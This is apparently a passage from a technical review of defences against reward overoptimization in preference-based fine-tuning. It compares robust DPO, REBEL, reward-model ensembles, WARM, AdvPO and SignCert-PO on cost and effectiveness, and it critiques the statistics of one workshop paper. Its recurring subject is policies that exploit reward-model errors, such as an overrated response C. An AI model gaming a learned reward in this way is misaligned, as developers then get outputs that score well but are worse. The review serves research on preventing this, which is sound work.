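Centring the ball on new responses has an advantage over robust DPO because the protection follows the policy as it changes. But the loss measures how badly the policy fits the reward differences, not how wrong the rewards are. In the earlier example, the reward model scores the unseen response C at 2, A at 0.405 and B at 0. At the start of a round the policy has not yet changed, so the loss on each pair is the squared reward difference: 4 for C and B, 2.54 for C and A, and 0.16 for A and B. If the three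 pairs are equally common and τ = 1, the KL weights put 98% of the total on the two pairs that contain C, so the robust update mostly fits the policy to the reward model's error on C.

The theory assumes that errors in the reward differences average out to zero, which excludes this case. Under that assumption, and with linear rewards and log-linear policies, Sahu and Wells prove that the error in each round's policy parameters shrinks like n^(−1/2) for the Wasserstein and KL balls. Halving the error then takes four times as much data, rather than the sixteen times implied by Xu and colleagues' bound for robust DPO. Sahu and Wells also identify a gap in Xu and colleagues' proof, which applies bounds for a fixed model to a model chosen using the same data.

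Their own result requires the sampled pairs to provide varied information in every round, which becomes harder as optimization continues. Once a policy gives C 94% of the time, about 89% of its pairs contain the same response twice and provide no information about relative rewards.

### What the REBEL experiments measure

Sahu and Wells repeated two of Xu and colleagues' tests. When the reward shifted from fear toward anger, ordinary REBEL declined similarly to DPO. The robust versions of both were steadier, and chi-squared REBEL was the steadiest. In the test with pairs of objectives, the robust versions of REBEL beat robust DPO on objectives absent from training.

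The emotion test compares the methods at different regularization strengths. DPO used β = 0.1, while REBEL used η = 0.01 for 40 rounds, which corresponds to β = 2.5 if each update is exact. According to the appendix, however, every method used the fine-tuned model as a fixed reference, which would make REBEL's β 100. This problem does not affect the comparison between REBEL and its robust versions.

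In a third test, Llama models learned from pairs scored by a reward model and then ranked pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which training moved the log-odds toward the response people preferred.

| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
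| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

DRO improves implied-reward accuracy on both models, by 2 to 3.5 points for REBEL and 1.3 to 2.5 for DPO, with reported uncertainties of 1 to 1.6 points per score. Sahu and Wells write that all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants, but ordinary REBEL scores slightly below KLDPO on both models. More importantly, Rafailov and colleagues found this kind of accuracy to be nearly unrelated to the quality of generated text. None of the three tests measures quality as the policy moves further from its starting point, so they don't show whether robust REBEL delays overoptimization.

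### A cautious DPO model, then reinforcement learning

Developers can also train with DPO first and continue with reinforcement learning. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe. One would expect it to be safer, because the policy starts the second stage near responses similar to the reward model's training data.

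They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on general preference data at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then optimized each version on GSM8K math problems against the average score of three small reward models, using exact-answer accuracy as the true reward. To calculate a damage score, they divided the learned and true rewards by their starting values and added up how far the learned reward exceeded the true one over the second stage. The score rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

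This result is weak evidence for several reasons:

- There were three conditions and the paper reports no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right for a rank correlation.
- The gap between the learned and true rewards is negative for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean that the learned reward overestimates quality, but by their definition it means that the true reward grew more. The damage score counts only the positive gaps.
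- At the lowest β, the gap reaches about −3 million. This could happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula then divides later accuracies by roughly 0.0000001. A later accuracy of 36% would give about this value. Almost every correct answer would then cancel any measured damage, which would make the low-β run look safe.
- The second-stage penalty is also proportional to β, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the first stage from that of the second.

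The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the measured entropies (how spread out the next-word probabilities are) were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β policy's entropy rose slightly in the second stage. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data, though the models' scores for them differed more from one another. In the paper's proposition, entropy falls as β rises, but the derivative in its proof has the opposite sign.

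### Whether the protection survives

The exact solutions give a clearer answer than this experiment. Suppose DPO reaches the optimal policy for an implied reward r₁ at β₁, and reinforcement learning then optimizes a reward r₂ at β₂, with the DPO model as its reference. The final policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

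Robust DPO changes only the r₁ term. In the 70/30 example, robust DPO with a radius of 0.1 and β₁ = 1 gives response A 60% of the time, and ordinary DPO gives it 70%. A second stage with an ordinary reward model at β₂ = 0.1 raises these rates to 99.986% and 99.991%, which removes almost all of the protection. A milder second stage at β₂ = 2 raises them to 70% and 78%, which keeps most of the difference. If the second stage instead penalizes divergence from the original reference policy, the r₁ term drops out and the first stage has no effect on the exact solution.

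For unseen responses, the second stage can cause the problem that DPO avoided. The DPO policy that left C at 32% gives it 93% after reinforcement learning at β₂ = 0.5 with the reward model that scores C at 2. Real training stops before the exact solution, so a cautious starting policy can still matter. Its caution may also persist on prompts that the second stage never uses. But a developer who plans strong reinforcement learning after DPO can't rely on the first stage for protection and has to build safeguards into the second stage's reward or penalty.

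## What each form of protection costs

A full ensemble uses the most resources, because every extra reward model adds its own memory, training time and scoring time. Lighter substitutes cut the memory to nearly that of one reward model, but most protect against fewer errors, and several detect only uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. DRO losses on the comparisons add very little computation but address a different problem. With many of these methods, finding a good setting takes more compute than running the method.

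### The price of a full ensemble

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB and five of them take about 70 GB. On an 80 GB graphics processor, that leaves about 10 GB for the policy and the reference policy.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed an ensemble of four models with 1.1 billion parameters each. Training took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch took 4.04 times as long. How much this slows policy training depends on the share of time spent scoring. If scoring takes a tenth of each step with one reward model, using four makes the step about 30% longer.

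Training the ensemble members is the larger burden at 7 billion parameters. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a reward model took about one day on eight A100 processors and a PPO run took about two. Training five members one after another would increase the total from about three days to seven.

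Using smaller reward models keeps an ensemble's total size down. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model of 1 billion parameters with an ensemble of three 410-million-parameter models, and a training step took about 7.5 seconds with either. But a gold model preferred the ensemble-trained policy's summaries to human-written ones only 6.1% of the time, down from 15.7% before reinforcement learning. An ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter models did no better, at 5.9%, so the members' small size did not cause the drop.

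### Several heads or adapters on one network

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer, the head, computes a score as a weighted sum of them. The members of a multi-head ensemble share the network that computes the features, but each has its own head. With 4,096 features, as in 7-billion-parameter Llama models, a head takes about 8 KB, so five heads take 41 KB in total. Using five separate reward models instead would mean adding four more models, which take 56 GB.

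In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), the reward is the lowest score from three heads of one reward model. Training used 25% label noise, a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy's gold scores were similar to those with three separate reward models. Each separate model needed three passes over the data, and one pass each did not prevent overoptimization. The multi-head model needed only one pass in total, cutting training roughly ninefold.

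This is the only direct test here in which a substitute requiring less compute kept about all of a full ensemble's benefit, and it used one small model family. The substitute may well keep less of the benefit elsewhere. If the features are fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the head's weights, so heads trained to the minimum differ only in directions that the comparisons don't determine, where each keeps something of its random start. That disagreement is useful, but all the heads use the same features. If the network gives a sound answer and a formulaic one almost the same features, no head with moderate weights can separate them, and the heads will agree on the mistake. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the model's error, and suggest that the summarization task explains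 the difference.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ in more than the last layer. It leaves the network's weights fixed and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to selected weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters on Llama2-7B that together had 1.25% of its parameters. The adapters take up about 175 MB, so the whole ensemble takes up 14.2 GB instead of the 70 GB needed for five full models.

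Adapters trained separately tend to end up alike, so Zhai and colleagues stack the ensemble members' matrices and add a training term that favours stacks spanning many independent directions. Computing this term requires a singular value decomposition, which adds training time. Without the term, the members' disagreement rose early in policy training and then stopped distinguishing good responses from overoptimized ones. With it, disagreement rose gradually. A policy trained on the members' average score still overoptimized, but subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average stopped this in the summarization task over four seeds.

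They compare against a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so their results do not show how much of a full ensemble's benefit remains with adapters. Adapters mainly save memory. Each one changes the computation inside the network, so five members still need about five scoring passes. Zhang and colleagues warn that these passes can become a serious bottleneck.

### Averaging the members into one model

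Scoring with a weight-averaged reward model (WARM) takes only the memory and time of one model. Developers train several reward models from the same starting point under different conditions, then average their parameters. Training still takes as long as it would for an ensemble of the same size. Fu and Xue tested a version that averages three models trained with different learning rates.

If the members shared their features and differed only in their heads, the averaged model would give exactly the average of their scores. With differences deeper in the network, this holds only approximately, so WARM approximates the mean rule. It can cancel errors specific to one member, but a single averaged model provides no disagreement to subtract and no lowest score to take. It therefore lacks the conservatism that let the other two rules avoid overoptimization under best-of-n sampling in the tests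 of Coste and colleagues.

Fu and Xue propose a variant that trains only one enlarged model. They copy some of the network's layers eight times, train the copies together on the comparisons, and merge them into one set of layers. One copy, which processes all text, gets a fixed weight of 0.75. Training took two hours, and scoring took as long as it does with a single model. In their plots, the versions that sent each word through four or six of the other copies during training generally had higher gold scores than both WARM and the four-member ensembles.

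The quality of the answers differed less. The version with six active copies beat the mean ensemble's policy 22.0% of the time and lost 17.6%, with ties on the rest, while the version with four won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The reward models were also very weak. The ordinary one ranked only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, worse than guessing, so the cost figures carry over to other settings more reliably than the quality figures do.

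### A confidence region from the last layer

AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses one reward model and asks how far its last-layer weights could be from the right ones. With e for the features of a response, they define

$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum covers all responses in the reward model's training data, λ is a small constant and b sets the size of the region. U is large for responses whose features point in directions that the training data rarely contain. Suppose the squared values of one feature add up to 10,000 over the data and those of another to 100. One extra unit of the second feature then adds ten times as much uncertainty.

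Training maximizes the average reward under the worst weights in the region, measured relative to reference responses. The inner minimum has a closed form. If g is the policy's average features minus those of the reference responses, the penalty is

$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

The matrix for 4,096 features takes 67 MB at 32-bit precision, and evaluating U takes about 17 million multiplications per response, which is negligible compared with a pass through the network. In practice the overhead may be larger. When Ono and colleagues implemented the method themselves, training steps took 45% longer than without protection for a 1-billion-parameter policy and 53% longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Processing the reference responses may account for part of the extra time.

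The region also misses a kind of error that matters for preference data. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between the features of two compared responses, but M adds up the features of each response separately. In the earlier case, raters compare refusals only with refusals and answers only with answers. With 10,000 pairs of each kind and a feature that is 1 for refusals and 0 for answers, M's entry for that feature is 20,000, so the uncertainty about its weight looks tiny. But the feature cancels in every pair, so any weight on it fits the data equally well. A matrix built from within-pair differences, like the one in a Bayesian variant that Ono and colleagues describe, would show that the data don't determine this weight.

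Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the final policies, and human annotators decided the cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. AdvPO beat an ensemble of three smaller models by 77 to 20 on 100 summarization prompts and by 43.0% to 30.5% on 200 dialogue prompts. It beat an ensemble of five LoRA members by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison against an ensemble of full-size models. Some of AdvPO's lead also comes from the reference responses. It beat plain PPO by 75 summaries to 18, but it beat PPO with the same reference responses by only 55 to 39, a lead of 16 with a standard error of about 10.

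### Weights from the sign of the advantage

The method of Ono and colleagues, SignCert-PO, needs neither a second reward model nor the data that trained the first. It works with a variant of GRPO, in which a response's advantage A_j is its score minus the average score of its group. The sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the response more or less probable. With h_j for a response's features and h̄ for the group's average features, the smallest change in the head's weights that reverses the sign is Δ_j, and the method replaces the advantage with Ã_j:

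$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},\qquad \tilde A_j=A_j\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)$$

The threshold ε is set in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below it. For those responses the factor is negative, which reverses the direction of the update.

The earlier example with an overrated response C shows when this helps. A, B and C score 0.405, 0 and 2, so their advantages are −0.40, −0.80 and 1.20. If all three lie at distance 1 from the group's average features and ε is 0.4, the adjusted advantages are 0.00, −0.40 and 0.80, so the policy still moves toward C. If C lies at distance 4 and the others at 2.1, the adjusted advantages are 0.44, 0.04 and −0.40, so the policy moves away from C and toward A. The protection depends on C having unusual features, and it would penalize an excellent but unusual response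 in the same way.

The method adds very little computation because scoring already produces the features it uses. Steps took 7.47 seconds with protection and 7.54 without it on the smaller policy, and 10.78 and 10.67 seconds on the larger one. After training on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the gold model rated the policy's answer above the human-written one 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% without protection and 47.0% with AdvPO. The method had the highest score in five of six settings. In the sixth it scored 66.0%, slightly below unprotected training at 66.9% and well below BSPO, the penalty for poorly supported responses, at 78.3%.

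Much of the 39-point gain comes from avoiding a late collapse. At their best points during training, the protected policy reached 62.1% and the unprotected one 55.8%, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain about six points from the method. The method doesn't replace the KL penalty, since at β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without the method.

### What the robust losses cost

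Reweighting comparisons within a batch adds almost no computation, since it needs only one sort of the losses, but it makes training noisier. A weighted average with weights w is about as noisy as an equal-weight average of 1/Σw² comparisons. For a batch of 16, that is 13 comparisons at a total-variation radius of 0.1 and 4 at a radius of 0.4. Larger batches barely help at the 0.4 radius, because the comparison with the highest loss always receives at least 40% of the weight, which keeps the effective number below 6.25. Training then needs more steps or a smaller learning rate to average out the noise.

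DPO-PRO avoids this problem because it doesn't reweight comparisons. One pass through the policy gives the losses for both possible labels, since they depend on the same margin, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues call the added computation negligible, and the method's gradient is exact, whereas other robust forms of DPO rely on approximations.

The method's main expense is obtaining soft labels. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several annotators' votes, querying a judge model repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. Collecting five votes per pair costs as much as labelling five times as many pairs once. If 70% of raters prefer response A, the share estimated from five votes has a standard error of 0.20, while a radius of 0.048 guards against a shift of only 0.10 in that share. All five votes agree 17% of the time, and that pair then gets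 no protection. A reward model gives smoother labels but brings back, for labelling only, a component that DPO was meant to remove.

WDPO's penalty on the slope of the loss requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and training must then differentiate the penalty. A straightforward implementation adds at least one backward pass per step. The regret bonus of Wang and colleagues takes much less computation because it uses only the scores and probabilities of responses the policy has already generated.

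### Tuning as a cost

Each value of a radius or penalty weight needs its own training run. Zhang and colleagues tried four sizes for AdvPO's region. If a PPO run takes two days, trying four sizes adds six days to a single run, while training four more reward models adds four. A method that saves memory can therefore use more processor time than the ensemble it replaces, at least until a developer has found a setting that carries over to new runs. An ensemble that subtracts a variance penalty also has a weight to tune, but one that uses the lowest-score rule does not.

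In the experiments described earlier, the hyperparameter search ranged from three radii for DPO-PRO to five strengths and four smoothing temperatures for the best regret method. Ono and colleagues tried six thresholds for their own method, four region sizes for AdvPO and three settings for BSPO. They list no values tried for the ensemble's penalty weight, and a lack of tuning may help explain the ensemble's poor results.

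A method also tends to look better by luck when it gets more attempts. The best of six equally good runs is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. With a standard deviation of about 2 points between seeds, luck alone gives the method with six runs an average advantage of about one point.

The choice of judge matters more. Ono and colleagues selected every method's settings using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, and the regret experiments also used gold scores. A developer with such a good and affordable gold model could train the policy against it directly. Results tuned this way show what a method can achieve but may overstate what a developer would get.

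AdvPO chose its region without a gold model, by looking for the highest reward on validation prompts among settings where the measured uncertainty stayed stable late in training. This procedure is realistic, but both signals come from the same reward model, so C passes both checks if it has ordinary features and too high a score.

### The same protection or a different one

The table collects the costs. "New responses" means those that the policy writes during training.

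| Method | Extra models | Extra computation | Settings to tune | Where it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of five | Four reward models | About five times the reward training and scoring | Penalty weight, or none for the lowest score | New responses |
| Multi-head ensemble | None | Negligible | Number of heads | New responses, through the last layer |
| LoRA ensemble | Five adapters, about 1% of parameters | One scoring pass per adapter, plus the diversity term | Penalty weight, diversity weight | New responses |
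| WARM | None after training | Training of every member | Which members to average | New responses, if members' errors differ |
| AdvPO | None | Up to 53% more time per step | Size of the region | New responses with unusual features |
| SignCert-PO | None | About 1% or less | Threshold share | New responses with unusual features |
| Regret bonus | None | Negligible | Radius, smoothing temperature | New responses |
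| Reweighting comparisons | None | Negligible per step, noisier gradients | Radius | Prompts, response pairs and labels |
| DPO-PRO | None, or a judge for soft labels | Negligible | Radius | Labels |
| WDPO | None | At least one more backward pass | Radius | Prompts, response pairs and labels |

The methods that act on the reward but need less compute than a full ensemble also protect against reward errors, but they catch fewer of them. Separate reward models can differ in their features as well as their weights, and LoRA members can too, to a smaller degree. Multi-head ensembles and AdvPO cover only uncertainty in the last layer, and SignCert-PO covers only changes to that layer that would reverse an update. A full ensemble misses errors that all its reward models share, and the methods that need less compute miss them too, unless the errors happen to coincide with unusual features.

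The robust losses instead protect against problems in the preference data, so a developer could combine them with a multi-head reward model, using little extra compute, by training that model on reweighted comparisons. Errors in the features the heads share would remain.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute and memory than any of these substitutes because it has no reward model to store or run. In the summarization test of Ono and colleagues, ordinary DPO finished at 49.2%, unprotected GRPO at 21.0%, and SignCert-PO, which added almost nothing to the step time, at 60.0%. At their best points during training, DPO reached 52.3% and unprotected GRPO 55.8%. For this small model, DPO was a better choice than unprotected GRPO for a developer who could not tell when to stop reinforcement learning, but SignCert-PO finished ahead of both.
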